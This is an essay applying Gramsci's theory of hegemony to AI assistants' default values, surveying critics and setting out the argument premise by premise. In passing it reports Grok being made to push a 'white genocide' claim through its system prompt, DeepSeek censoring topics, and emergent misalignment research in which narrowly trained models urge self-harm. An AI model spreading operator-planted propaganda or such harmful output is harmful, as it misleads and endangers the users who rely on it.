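# Gramsci's theory of hegemony as a model of how AI assistants influence what people believe

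## Gramsci's theory of rule through consent, and what an assistant's default values are

Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) was an Italian journalist and revolutionary who led the Communist Party of Italy from 1924 and wrote his most influential work in a Fascist prison. He is known above all for his theory of hegemony, which holds that the ruling groups of modern states govern mainly by winning consent, so that much of their outlook passes for common sense, and keep force in reserve for when consent fails. In his introduction to *The Antonio Gramsci Reader* (2000), the historian Eric Hobsbawm mentions a dictionary of modern thought whose entry on Gramsci gives only his name, three words of description, his dates and an instruction to look under "hegemony". Gramsci did not always use the word in the same sense, so whether it also fits the AI assistants that people now consult for answers and advice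 depends on which sense is meant.

The theory grew out of the question of why the Bolsheviks could take power in 1917 in Russia, a mostly peasant country with little industry, while capitalism survived in Western Europe, where Marxists had expected it to fall first. Gramsci was editing a socialist review in Turin when workers occupied the city's factories in 1919 and 1920. The occupations ended in defeat, and in October 1922 the king invited Mussolini to lead a government. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* recounts, by September 1926 he was writing that the ruling class of an advanced capitalist country had "political and organizational reserves" which Russia's had lacked. An economic crisis did not by itself bring such a state down, because other groups came to its support. In much of his prison writing, he tried to identify those reserves.

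The Fascist police arrested Gramsci on 8 November 1926, although he had formal immunity as a member of parliament. At his trial the prosecutor said that "we must stop this brain from functioning for twenty years", and the court sentenced him to slightly more than twenty. He died in April 1937, the month his reduced sentence ended. Between 1929 and 1935 he had filled some three thousand pages of notebooks, none of them ready for print. A censor might read any page, so he called Marx "the founder of the philosophy of praxis" and often called classes "social groups". Quintin Hoare and Geoffrey Nowell Smith, who edited and translated Gramsci's *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* (1971), warn that any unequivocal statement about the aim of his project is "necessarily speculative" (p. xi). Editors arranged the notes by subject. His terms change meaning from one note to the next, and he left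 no final version to show which sense he preferred.

### Leadership, domination and the state

Gramsci comes closest to defining hegemony in a note on Italian history, where he writes that a social group's supremacy shows itself in two ways, as "domination" and as "intellectual and moral leadership" (p. 57). The group dominates its opponents, by armed force if need be, and leads the groups that are akin to it or allied with it. It must already lead before it wins government, since this is one of the main conditions for winning it, and it must keep leading afterwards, however firmly it holds power. In the strict sense, hegemony means only this leadership, but in some notes he uses the word more loosely, for the position of a group that both leads and dominates.

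Hoare and Nowell Smith point out that "hegemony" has another opposite in the notebooks, "corporate" (p. xiv). A group is corporate while it only defends its own economic position, as a guild does. It becomes hegemonic when it seeks to lead society at large, and it then has to sacrifice part of its immediate interest to keep the support of others. The people it leads usually get something real in return, which is easy to miss when "hegemony" is used as a grand word for manipulation. A working definition of hegemony is therefore leadership by one social group that rests largely on the consent of others, with coercion held in reserve.

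Gramsci traces this consent to civil society, which he distinguishes from political society within the superstructure (p. 12). Political society consists of the courts, the police, the army and the administration, and it exercises "direct domination". Civil society consists of the many bodies that people commonly call private, such as churches, newspapers, clubs, parties, unions and, in his usage, schools. He judged that schools and churches were the biggest cultural organisations in every country by number of people employed, followed by the press and the book trade, and added that doctors, army officers and lawyers also do a fair amount of cultural work alongside their main jobs (p. 342). Civil society cannot impose formal penalties, yet it "exerts a collective pressure" on customs, morals and ways of thinking (p. 242). People can come under this pressure without being formal members of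 any of these bodies. In a note on French associations, Gramsci asked whether the readers of a newspaper form an organisation, and left the question open (p. 265).

Gramsci put "spontaneous" in quotation marks when he applied it to consent. He thought the great mass of people go along with the general direction of social life because the dominant group has prestige, which comes from its place in the world of production (p. 12). Coercion falls on those who do not consent "either actively or passively". It is also held ready for use against everyone in moments of crisis, when consent fails. Gramsci's idea of consent therefore ranges from enthusiasm to mere acquiescence, and his readers still argue over what should count. He was clear that rulers have to cultivate consent. The state asks for it, "but it also 'educates' this consent" through political and trade associations that it leaves in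 private hands (p. 259).

Gramsci brings these ideas together in his most famous formula, which says that the state equals political society plus civil society, "in other words hegemony protected by the armour of coercion" (p. 263). In this image, rulers govern mostly through hegemony, and coercion matters when someone attacks it. The formula is inconsistent with the note on page 12, where "the State" means only the coercive level. Elsewhere he goes further than the formula and says that civil society "is the State itself" (p. 261).

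Gramsci defended the wider sense of the state in his reply to the French writer Daniel Halévy, who had found that the most important events in France since 1870 owed little to elected bodies and much to capitalist firms, general staffs and senior officials unknown to the public. Gramsci replied that this only showed how narrowly Halévy understood the state (p. 261). If private bodies organise the consent on which government rests, they do part of the governing, whether or not a minister directs them. The narrow sense is also useful because it distinguishes a newspaper column from a prison sentence, which feel very different to the person on the receiving end. The notebooks use both senses, so a reader has to check each time which one Gramsci means.

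The last term in this group is the historical bloc. Orthodox Marxists separated an economic base from the superstructure of law, politics and ideas that rested on it, and treated the ideas as a reflection of the base. Gramsci wanted to study the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a historical bloc as a composite of classes and other social forces that a particular form of hegemony joins politically and culturally. Italy before Fascism illustrates the idea. Northern industrialists and southern landowners had struck a precarious bargain. Admired liberal thinkers, above all the philosopher Benedetto Croce, made it respectable, which helped keep radical southern intellectuals from allying with the peasants. Shared ideas hold such an alliance together, and Gramsci says the hard problem for any outlook that has become a movement is to preserve the unity of the bloc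 which it "serves to cement" (p. 328).

### Intellectuals and common sense

Gramsci calls the people who build consent intellectuals. He thought it a mistake to define them by the mental nature of their work, because even the most mechanical job takes some thought. Everyone is an intellectual in that sense, he says, but "not all men have in society the function of intellectuals" (p. 9). He adds in a footnote that everyone fries a couple of eggs at some time, but we do not conclude that everyone is a cook. The function belongs to people whom society gives the task of organising, explaining and persuading, so a factory manager, a civil servant or a parish priest qualifies as fully as a poet does. Gramsci calls such people the dominant group's "deputies" (p. 12).

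Gramsci sorted intellectuals by their tie to a class. Organic intellectuals grow up together with a class and make it aware of its function. The capitalist entrepreneur, for example, brings with him the industrial technician, the economist and the organisers of a new culture and a new legal system (p. 5). Traditional intellectuals, for whom the clergy are his model, are already in place when a new class rises. Because they feel an unbroken continuity with their predecessors, they present themselves as "autonomous and independent of the dominant social group" (p. 7). Gramsci rejected this claim but thought that their belief in it had large political consequences. His favourite example was Croce, who felt close to Aristotle and Plato but did not hide his links with the heads of Fiat and of the chemicals firm Montecatini (p. 8). A class on its way to dominance tries to win over the traditional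 intellectuals, and it succeeds faster the more organic intellectuals it produces at the same time (p. 10).

The deputies work on common sense. Gramsci's *senso comune* is closer to "what everybody thinks" than to the sound practical judgement that the English phrase praises. It is the uncritical and often inconsistent stock of beliefs that people in a given time and place take for granted. Some of it comes from religion and folklore, some from old philosophy and half-remembered science, and some from the language itself. Gramsci writes that a person who gets his view of the world this way is "strangely composite", with Stone Age elements alongside the principles of an advanced science (p. 324). History has left in him "an infinity of traces, without leaving an inventory". Each social stratum has its own common sense, which keeps changing as scientific ideas and philosophical opinions enter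 ordinary life (p. 326).

Gramsci called sound judgement good sense (*buon senso*) and described it as the "healthy nucleus" inside common sense (p. 328). One of his examples was the popular advice to be philosophical about one's troubles. The advice is partly a call for resignation, but it also means stopping to think instead of being carried away by violent impulses. Gramsci thought this second part was worth keeping and making more coherent. He therefore held that criticism had to begin from what people already half knew, rather than replace common sense with a correct theory.

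People can also hold beliefs that their own conduct contradicts. Gramsci describes a worker with two "theoretical consciousnesses (or one contradictory consciousness)" (p. 333). One is implicit in what he does and unites him with his fellow workers. The other is expressed in what he says, and he has inherited it from the past and absorbed it uncritically. If the two conflict strongly enough, he may become passive, unable to choose or act. Gramsci thought self-deception might explain this contradiction in a few individuals but not in great masses of people, where the cause had to be social. A subordinate group professes views it has borrowed from another group, out of submission, and sincerely believes that it lives by them (p. 327). What people say they believe is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of the beliefs they act on.

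Gramsci was sceptical that argument could change any of this. Suppose a man of the people loses a debate to someone better educated. If he changed his mind because he lost, Gramsci observes, he would have to change it every time he met a cleverer opponent (p. 339). He keeps his view because people like him share it, and because he remembers once hearing good reasons for it, though he can no longer repeat them. Logic and the authority of experts have some influence, mostly on people already in doubt. Otherwise, beliefs change through steady contact and repetition, which Gramsci calls the best means of teaching "for working on the popular mentality" (p. 340).

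Gramsci thought the Catholic Church had understood this best. It repeated its case tirelessly, and it kept learned and simple believers from drifting into two religions by imposing "an iron discipline on the intellectuals" (p. 331). It could still be a little duplicitous. Gramsci retells an anecdote in which a cardinal explains to an English Protestant that common Neapolitans have to believe in the miracles of San Gennaro, but educated people don't (p. 332). He thought his own party should keep the same close contact with simple people, but for the opposite purpose of raising them to a higher view of life.

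### Trenches, and a nation made from above

Gramsci used these terms to answer the question about Russia, borrowing the language of the First World War. A war of manoeuvre is a frontal assault, which in politics means seizing the state directly. A war of position is trench warfare, the slow capture of one strongpoint after another in civil society. The assault worked in Russia because there was little behind the front line: "the State was everything, civil society was primordial and gelatinous" (p. 238). In the West the state was only an outer ditch, with "a powerful system of fortresses and earthworks" behind it. Gramsci dated the change to the decades after 1870, when mass parties, large unions and denser bureaucracies developed, though he excepted colonies and what he called backward countries (p. 243). A war of position is a mutual siege that demands huge sacrifices, but once won it is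 "decisive definitively" (p. 239). Later writers use the term counter-hegemony for the organised effort to replace one prevailing common sense with another.

The idea was less Gramsci's own than his notes suggest. He casts Trotsky as the theorist of the frontal attack, but Hoare and Nowell Smith object that Trotsky was the chief opponent of that doctrine in the Soviet military debates of 1920 and 1921. They quote a speech Trotsky gave to the Communist International in 1922, with Gramsci present (p. 236). In it, he warned that it would be hard to catch the European bourgeoisie by surprise, and that the workers would run into its "heaviest reserves" on the way to power. Gramsci added an account of what those reserves consisted of, and he counted schools, churches and newspapers among them.

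Gramsci applied his vocabulary at greatest length to the Risorgimento, the movement that united Italy in the middle of the nineteenth century. Two parties competed to direct it. The Moderates, who followed Cavour, the chief minister of Piedmont, wanted a constitutional monarchy. The Action Party of Mazzini and Garibaldi was republican and nominally more popular. In Gramsci's terms the Moderates were literally organic intellectuals of the upper classes, since the same men wrote the pamphlets and owned the estates and companies (p. 60). The country's teachers and administrators drifted towards them spontaneously, without a detailed programme to attract them. The Action Party spoke for no particular class. To become an independent force it would have had to win the peasants through land reform, but its leaders rejected it for fear of a terror like the French one of 1793 (p. 61). So the Moderates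 came to lead their rivals as well. King Victor Emmanuel II supposedly boasted that he had the Action Party "in his pocket", and Gramsci thought the boast was accurate (p. 57).

Most Italians had no part in making the resulting state. Gramsci calls this a passive revolution, a phrase he took from Vincenzo Cuoco, a conservative who had written about the short-lived Neapolitan republic of 1799. It means change from above that absorbs opposition without handing over power, or, as Gramsci also puts it, a "revolution" without a "revolution" (p. 59). The absorption continued for decades after unification, and Italians called it *trasformismo*. Governments drew in the opposition's able men one at a time, until the parties of left and right no longer differed in substance and the groups these men might have led were left without leaders. Gramsci calls this effect "decapitation" (p. 59).

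Gramsci thought that in the Risorgimento the Moderates had real hegemony over the educated classes, who followed them willingly, but failed to lead the peasants of the South and mostly dominated them instead. The cultural unity on which patriots prided themselves was "confined, however, to a very thin stratum of the population", and the rest knew nothing of it (p. 63). A group can therefore be hegemonic over some people while simply holding power over others in the same country, so a claim that it "has hegemony" should specify over whom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gramsci suggested that Fascism, which preserved the existing distribution of property while reorganising much else, might count as a passive revolution too.

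### How a norm of speech forms

Gramsci trained as a linguist at the University of Turin and returned to linguistics in 1935, in one of his last notebooks. In an article for the journal *Circula*, Schwarze and Rossi trace his remarks on language through the notebooks. They describe a move from an approach he took from Croce to an early kind of sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies with social position. His notes on grammar in Notebook 29 show how consent and pressure work even in a conversation between two people.

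Gramsci begins by saying that everybody speaks according to some grammar without knowing it. There is also a normative grammar, a set of rules about correct speech, which exists even where nobody has written it down. It arises from "reciprocal monitoring, reciprocal teaching and reciprocal 'censorship'" (p. 354 of the *Reader*). People ask one another "What do you mean?", tell one another to be clearer, mimic and tease. These small corrections produce what he calls a grammatical conformism, which no one has decreed. The pressure is mutual but unequal. A peasant who moves to the city ends up talking like its residents, and country people imitate townspeople. The subaltern classes (Gramsci's word for groups in a subordinate position) try to talk like the dominant classes and the intellectuals.

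Norms that form in this way are patchy, each covering a locality or a social layer. A written grammar, the kind schools teach, is meant for the whole nation. Writing one means choosing one form of the language as the only one fit to be common to all. It therefore "always presupposes a 'choice'", which makes it a political act (p. 355). Gramsci lists the channels through which the chosen form can spread: schools, newspapers, popular and artistic writers, the theatre and sound films, radio, public meetings, and conversation between more and less educated people, to which he thought scholars paid too little attention (p. 356). In his view, organised effort speeds up a process already under way, but "one cannot foresee or establish" what language will come out of it.

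Gramsci supported teaching standard Italian in schools, even to children who spoke dialect. The philosopher Giovanni Gentile, Mussolini's education minister, had wanted to drop formal grammar from the schools and let children pick up the language by living it. Gramsci called this a "liberalism" of the most bizarre kind (p. 358). If schools stop teaching the norm, children of the educated class still learn standard Italian at home, from parents who tell them "this is how one says it", and everyone else loses the chance to learn it (p. 359). Some group's usage prevails whatever the schools do, so no option is neutral. A common standard can also be worth having, and Gramsci wanted one because he thought its absence kept ordinary Italians confined to their provinces. In his view, whenever Italians returned to the question of language, the governing groups needed "to reorganize the cultural hegemony"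 (p. 357).

### AI assistants and their default values

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational product that people use for answers, writing and advice. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Values enter it at three points. First, the developer trains the network on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web and from books. The network learns grammar and facts from this text, but also habits of judgement, such as which views writers argue for at length, which they apologise for and which they assume need no defence. Languages and groups that write more have more influence on these habits, and the developer's choice of what to filter out also shapes them. Second, post-training gives the network, which could otherwise continue any text in any voice, a fairly steady character. People write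 sample answers, human raters or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the network towards the better ones, sometimes using a written set of principles as a guide. Each comparison reflects somebody's idea of what is helpful, fair, polite or dangerous. Third, the developer, or an operator (a business that offers the assistant to its own customers), places standing instructions called a system prompt before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The system prompt steers the answers without changing the network, and even an instruction to be brief, or to send people with symptoms to a doctor, ranks one good above another.

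Default values are the priorities and judgements that an assistant expresses when neither user nor operator has asked for any in particular. If a Catholic charity instructs its assistant to follow church teaching on marriage, the answers on marriage no longer show the default, though the answers on money or schooling still may. Defaults are easiest to see in ordinary requests that do not seem to be about values. For example, a woman might write that her mother is eighty-two, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter, and ask what she should do. An assistant might start with the mother's right to decide for herself, go on to the daughter's need to protect her own job and health, and then set out home help, alarms and residential care. Or it might start with what a child owes a parent, ask which relatives live near enough to share the work, and bring up paid care only if the family cannot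 manage. Both answers could be kind, accurate and useful. The daughter asked for neither ordering, and even a bare list of options would have to put one of them first.

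## The argument that AI assistants exercise hegemony

An assistant that puts the mother's independence first in one conversation influences at most one family, but one that does so for millions of people begins to resemble the schools and newspapers where Gramsci looked for the sources of consent. Critics made this kind of comparison within months of ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (Jacobin, 2023), by the literary theorist Leif Weatherby, opens with a message that an office at Vanderbilt University sent after a shooting at another university. The message was boilerplate about community and care, and probably nobody would have noticed ChatGPT's involvement without a footnote crediting it with the first draft. After an outcry, the office apologised the next day.

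### How critics have applied Gramsci

In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a lecture at the University of Copenhagen, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman (2025) argued that training locks the outlook of the people who wrote the open web into a model. Wikipedia editors, bloggers, forum users, reporters and academics wrote a disproportionate share of it, and the large models all learn from overlapping parts of their writing. Zuckerman says the people who put text online are, as a group, WEIRD, an acronym from psychology for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. His own blog supplies about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to C4, a widely used collection of web text, and ranks 42,458th among its sources. Global Voices, a site he has helped lead for two decades to draw attention to writers outside the rich countries, ranks 876th.

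The text a model is trained on affects its biases. In one test that Zuckerman describes, researchers asked models which of two classmates, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman, was a bad driver. A model trained on C4 favoured Jewish characters over Muslim ones. The gap was smaller in a model trained on the *New York Times*, and a model trained on Al Jazeera showed none. Models also hide gaps in what the web covers by filling them with generic details, where a blank would show that something was missing. A Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's gets good openings from ChatGPT for stories set in London or Paris, but for Srinagar it supplies generic poor-country details "that would fool an American, but not a Kashmiri".

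Zuckerman also thinks these values are very hard to change, and his main evidence is Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI. Musk wanted an assistant that agreed with him, but Grok kept naming him as one of the biggest spreaders of misinformation on his own platform. His programmers rewrote the system prompt, and in May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked unrelated questions. Zuckerman infers that subtler methods had failed. He is guessing about what happened inside the company, and a botched system prompt is weak evidence about what careful post-training could do. Zuckerman expects the values to become even harder to change as new models learn from text that older ones wrote, and he hopes that language communities will build alternatives from texts they choose.

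Zuckerman does not make clear in his lecture who is leading whom. He counts himself part of the "historic bloc" whose knowledge the models encode. But a bloc in Gramsci's sense has a leading group, and it is hard to see how Wikipedia editors and forum users could be that group. If Elon Musk can't make Grok agree with him, an assistant's values are not simply its owner's either.

Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, attributes the ideological influence of AI models to their owners. He starts from Marx's idea of a dominant ideology, in which the views that a society regards as neutral truth reflect the interests of the class that owns its wealth. Profit-seeking companies build nearly all the major models, so he expects them to train the models towards liberal capitalism and users to see the result as neutral. He also takes from Gramsci the idea that hegemony changes people's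 concepts as well as their opinions, and he looks for a similar effect inside a model.

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings should lie close together. Kronlund-Drouault trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Trotskyist writing and measured the distances between certain words before and after. The distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345, while the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385. He acknowledges that he cherry-picked the words. A model trained on the same amount of cookery writing might have shifted too, so the figures need that comparison before they count as evidence about politics. At most, they show that someone can deliberately change a model's associations, not that the large developers do so on behalf of their class.

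He also acknowledges that the public complaints about political bias he knew of came from people on the right who objected to progressive answers, and that his simple class account doesn't explain conflicts over gender. A Marxist could reply that progressive views on gender do very little harm to the owners of capital. If so, answers about gender are poor evidence either way, and the test should be assistants' answers about property, wages and profit.

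In a later revision, Kronlund-Drouault added a discussion of emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Some researchers suspect that a single direction inside the model encodes what all the bad behaviour has in common. He suggests that this direction may measure how well behaviour fits a prevailing cultural hegemony. However, some of the bad behaviour, such as urging people to harm themselves, is condemned in societies with very different ruling groups.

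Bahrami (2025), a design researcher at Lancaster University, proposes replacing the concept of hegemony with "AIgemony", a form of influence that arises from people and AI systems acting on each other and that lets certain people shape "dominant narratives". One such narrative is the American Dream, which presents success as open to anyone who works hard and so makes failure look like a personal fault. He says AIgemony differs from classical hegemony in that it needs little doctrine and few institutions to sustain it, its operators can quickly retarget it at particular groups or individuals, and the systems themselves act with growing autonomy. He also says that people under AIgemony often don't notice it, whereas dominated groups used to be able to recognise their situation. This contrast is doubtful, since Gramsci's worker hadn't noticed whose views he was repeating either.

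Bahrami's more original claim is that AIgemony is unstable and does not automatically benefit elites. The tools that spread a narrative also help journalists check it and marginal groups respond to it. Elites use the same systems as everyone else, and may come to depend on selective information that keeps them from seeing through their own narrative. In this they may differ from Gramsci's cardinal, who did not believe in the miracles he thought good for the Neapolitans. The paper is mostly conceptual. Its one demonstration is a pair of ChatGPT sessions from August 2024, in which matching questions about each side's right to freedom in a conflict got noticeably different answers. This suggests uneven treatment but does not show whether anyone gained power by it.

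*Artificial Intelligence Hegemony* (Lyu, 2026) goes further and drops conscious leadership altogether. It argues that models reproduce the most common patterns in their data, platforms amplify the results, and a way of thinking becomes normal without anyone intending it. Much of Lyu's evidence fits this thesis badly, because it consists of synthetic images that people made and spread for political ends, such as pictures of Donald Trump among smiling Black supporters. The translation of the Chinese word *yinsi* is a better example. It usually becomes "privacy" in English, but in some contexts it suggests shame or improper concealment. A researcher who starts from an assistant's translation of *yinsi* as "privacy" may lose that tension before the research begins, even though nobody has censored anything.

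### The argument in four premises

These writers disagree about who is in charge, and none of them sets out the whole case step by step. Its strongest version has four premises:

1. Consent: users accept the assistant's framing without coercion and mostly without weighing alternatives.
2. Common sense: the assistant's answers carry a recognisable set of values, presented as ordinary good judgement.
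3. Leadership: those values express or serve the outlook of a group that is able to maintain them, and they help to keep that group's position secure.
4. Influence: widespread use moves users' beliefs and norms towards those values, and the change lasts.

The conclusion is that this group exercises hegemony through widely used assistants over the people who use them. Saying that the assistants themselves exercise hegemony is shorthand, since software is not a social group. In Gramsci's scheme, an assistant would be closer to the "deputies" who organise consent on a group's behalf.

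The argument's premises leave out force, which Gramsci considered part of the normal exercise of hegemony, as Humphrys (2024) stresses in *Hegemony as a Protean Concept*. An assistant has no police, so any coercion held in reserve would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the states that protect the developers' property and enforce their contracts. The argument can therefore establish, at most, the consensual part of hegemony.

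Whether users weigh alternatives is an empirical question. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people let an AI system form a belief for them and build later beliefs on it without ever examining it. Whether going along with an answer out of habit counts as consent is a conceptual question. Gramsci's usage allows it, because he counted passive acceptance as consent. The consent premise could fail in two ways. If users compare the answer with others and find it better, the assistant has persuaded them, as a good book might. If an employer or a school obliges them to follow it, they are under domination. The assistant's influence might be large in both cases, but it would not be hegemony.

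The common-sense premise is also partly empirical, since researchers can test whether the same values recur across answers. Whether an assistant passes its values off as good judgement is a matter of interpretation, because a view that every model shares may simply be correct. *How Woke is Grok?*, a preprint cited by Zuckerman, asked five models to rate the truth of pairs of contradictory claims. Grok agreed with the other four on nearly everything. But the claims ranged from the age of the earth to whether Trump is a liar, and agreement about the age of the earth is not evidence of hegemony. A better place to look for hegemony is the bland, familiar phrasing that Murru and Selva call an artificial common sense in *Senso comune artificiale*.

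This premise would fail if assistants told each user something different. Bahrami notes that AI can tailor a story to one person, whereas classical hegemony worked on beliefs that people held in common. Lanfranchi (2025), in *Hegemony in the Shadow of Post-Reality*, asks whether digital technology is dissolving shared common sense instead of imposing it. Her examples come mostly from social media, where ranking algorithms show each user different information. If assistants did the same, their developers might still have great influence, but there would be no common outlook for anyone to shape. Opponents would also be worse off, because Gramsci thought that they too must start from beliefs people already share.

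Conceptually, the argument depends most on the leadership premise. Anyone defending it has to say what counts as a group (the developers, their shareholders, the educated people who write the web, the United States) and what it means for values to serve that group. Whether the values actually help to keep the group secure is then a causal question. If this premise fails and the others hold, AI assistants make people think more alike without anyone leading them, which is homogenisation. Lyu would still call this hegemony. The word has been stretched before: Humphrys describes how Edward Said, and then more radically Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, moved it away from class and towards discourse. The stretched version loses Gramsci's explanation that an outlook persists because some group benefits from it and works to keep it in place.

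The premise can hold, however, even if developers employ no propagandists. Finelli (2025), in *Antonio Gramsci's Memory of the Future*, points to Gramsci's notes on American industry, in which capital generates culture directly through production, without the need for separate cultural institutions. Shahghasemi (2026), in *Minds at stake*, makes a similar point about AI companies. In a market that rewards control over information, firms can each pursue their own sales without conspiring, and users still get answers that the firms have optimised for purposes other than the users' own.

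The premise that assistants influence what people believe is wholly empirical. Testing it requires comparing people's beliefs with what they would have believed without an assistant, because hegemony usually preserves an existing common sense. An assistant that kept people from drifting away from the prevailing view would be doing what Gramsci described, yet surveys taken before and after people used it would show no change. If assistants make no lasting difference to what people would otherwise have believed, they merely reflect an outlook that other influences sustain.

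*Digital Domination* (2025) applies republican political theory, in which people are unfree whenever someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. Its examples include social media feed algorithms. By the same reasoning, critics would still have grounds to object to a developer that can change the default values of millions of conversations at will, even if it has not changed anyone's mind.

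### Rival theories of power over belief

Older theories of power over what people think fit some of the evidence better than hegemony does. The clearest example is propaganda, in which someone sends a chosen message for a chosen purpose, as xAI's programmers did when they put "white genocide" into Grok's instructions. Grok told users that it had been "instructed to accept" the claim as real. Censorship is similar, and *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square or Taiwanese independence. Users can notice a refusal or a strange digression, but the woman who asks about her mother has nothing comparable to notice, because either ordering of the options would look like sensible advice.

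The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" for the ability to get what one wants by attraction instead of threats or payment. He developed the idea to explain relations between states. A student in Jakarta who admires American technology and therefore wants Indonesia to copy American policy is responding to soft power, and she could say what attracts her. Gramsci's account fits better if she has used an assistant for years and now finds it odd that her cousins expect to live with their parents after marriage, but doesn't connect this reaction to America.

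Theories of cultural imperialism describe one country's culture displacing another's. For example, an assistant might offer Thanksgiving as an obvious family holiday to someone writing from Indonesia. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) examines this kind of dominance in language models. Hegemony can also operate within a single country. Gramsci developed the idea largely from how some Italians led others, and an American in Ohio could be as subject to an assistant's default values as someone in Jakarta. Both kinds of influence can occur even when a country's own government owns the model. *Sovereign AI* (2025) asks whether a country really controls a model that it built at home from texts carrying other countries' values, since the culture in the model might still be foreign.

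Michel Foucault's notion of power/knowledge is the closest rival to Gramsci's hegemony. For Foucault, power produces what counts as knowledge and determines who may speak with authority, and no single person or group holds it. A man might tell an assistant that he has slept badly since his brother died, receive a list of symptoms and a suggestion to track his mood, and begin to think of himself as a patient. Foucault could call that an effect of power even if no class gained from it, while a Gramscian would have to identify the group whose leadership it supports. By this test, Lyu's theory is closer to Foucault than to Gramsci, and Bahrami deliberately combines the two.

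In Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, companies claim human experience as raw material, turn it into predictions of behaviour and profit from them. Shahghasemi extends her account to generative AI, arguing that an assistant's answer often replaces the sources a search engine would have pointed to, and that this concentrates power over knowledge in a few firms. Zuboff's central mechanism is the extraction of data, but an assistant can have default values without it. For example, a student who runs a freely downloadable model on a laptop with no internet connection gives the developer no data but still gets the model's default values.

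## Consent: accepting a view without being forced or persuaded

Gramsci is an uncertain guide to the consent premise because his notes are inconsistent about how consent relates to force. The British historian Perry Anderson, in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (1976), thought Gramsci's growing fame had not clarified the matter. Historians, critics and party strategists were all using the term "hegemony", often in incompatible senses, and few had checked which sense his notes supported.

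### Consent and the force behind it

Anderson found three accounts of hegemony in Gramsci's notebooks. In the first, the state supplies only coercion; in the second, it also helps win consent; and in the third, it includes civil society. He thought all three were wrong and argued that the state and civil society both produce consent, but only the state may lawfully use violence.

Anderson also argued that elections do more to win consent than any newspaper, rejecting the view, popular on the left, that workers would vote capitalism away if newspapers and broadcasters did not talk them out of it. A feudal peasant accepted that his lord was his superior, whereas a modern voter believes that all citizens govern together, which Anderson calls "disbelief in the existence of any ruling class". This belief is strong partly because the vote is real and losing it would be a disaster for workers. AI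 assistants may win consent in a similar way. Users ask the question, can reject the answer and can demand another in a different tone. These freedoms are also real, and they may make users less likely to suspect that anyone else has set the terms of the conversation.

Anderson compared consent and force to paper money and the gold that once backed it. Only the paper circulated, but it kept its value because banks held the gold, and in a panic everyone wanted the gold. A government may likewise go for years without sending soldiers into the streets and still depend on being able to. Force also depends on consent, because soldiers have to be willing to obey. Pass (2019), in *A (Liberal) Sheep in (Marxist) Wolf's Clothing?*, similarly complains that readers who equate hegemony with leadership by consent have turned a Marxist idea into a liberal one.

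Some of the confusion comes from the word's history. Russian Marxists first used "hegemony" for the workers' leadership of other groups, above all the peasants, in a common struggle against the tsar. Gramsci extended it to the leadership that employers exercise over workers, whose interests conflict with theirs. Anderson argues that leadership can rest on consent alone between allies, but never between adversaries. Developers and users are partly allies and partly adversaries. A user wants a sound answer, and the developer usually wants to provide one, because sound answers sell. Their interests diverge over how many hours a day the user should spend with the product, or how strictly governments should regulate the company that makes it. Unforced agreement is more worrying on these subjects than on ones where their interests align.

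### From enthusiasm to resignation

Gramsci uses "consent" for several states of mind, which Femia (1981) ranked. At the top, people have adopted the dominant group's values as their own and feel a duty to uphold them. Lower down, people have only partly adopted those values, and they go along with an order they think unjust because they can't imagine another that would work.

Femia graded whole societies in the same way. Under "integral" hegemony, as in France after the Revolution, the mass of people are committed to the leading group almost without reservation. Under "decadent" hegemony, they still conform, but the group no longer advances everyone's interests and their loyalty has weakened. Under "minimal" hegemony, as in Italy after unification, only the elites agree with one another. Assistants could fit any of these grades. Users might think their assistant wise, or they might find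 it preachy and keep it because the alternatives are no better. It might also be that only developers, investors and officials share the assistant's outlook, and everyone else ignores it. The number of weekly users could be the same in all three cases.

Sau (2024), in *Hegemony and crisis*, offers a scheme that is simpler and easier to apply to one person. Active consent means following the rules and believing that they are good. Passive consent means following them without embracing them, out of necessity, peer pressure, fear or absorption in daily life. Some people who consent passively also resent the rules in private, which Sau calls "conceptual dissent". The consent premise requires only passive consent, but the larger claim that assistants shape what people believe requires some of that consent to become active.

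In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes explained how power could produce active consent. He distinguished three dimensions of power. The most visible is winning an open dispute, and a less visible one is keeping an issue off the agenda. The third is shaping what people want, so that no dispute arises because they see the existing order as natural or can't imagine an alternative. Lukes took one of his cases from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who studied two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both with filthy air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay largely to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly needed to say anything.

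The third dimension of power is hard to test, because if a person's contentment counts as a sign of power over her, nothing she says can count against the theory. Lukes replied that researchers have to show what people would otherwise have wanted, by watching what they do when the power over them weakens. He pointed to low-caste Indians whose religion supposedly reconciled them to their place, but who tried to raise their status or converted to another faith when they got the chance. The equivalent for assistants would be to see what users think after some months without one, or with one whose defaults differ, since agreement recorded during daily use can't show whether the assistant produced it.

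### Compliance without belief

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner doubted that subordinate groups had ever shared many of their rulers' beliefs. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980) they argued that the religion of medieval landowners, with its rules on marriage and legitimate birth, mainly helped the landowners keep their estates together. Many peasants had only a loose grasp of it. Modern workers held a jumble of views, some hostile to capitalism, and worked because they needed the wages.

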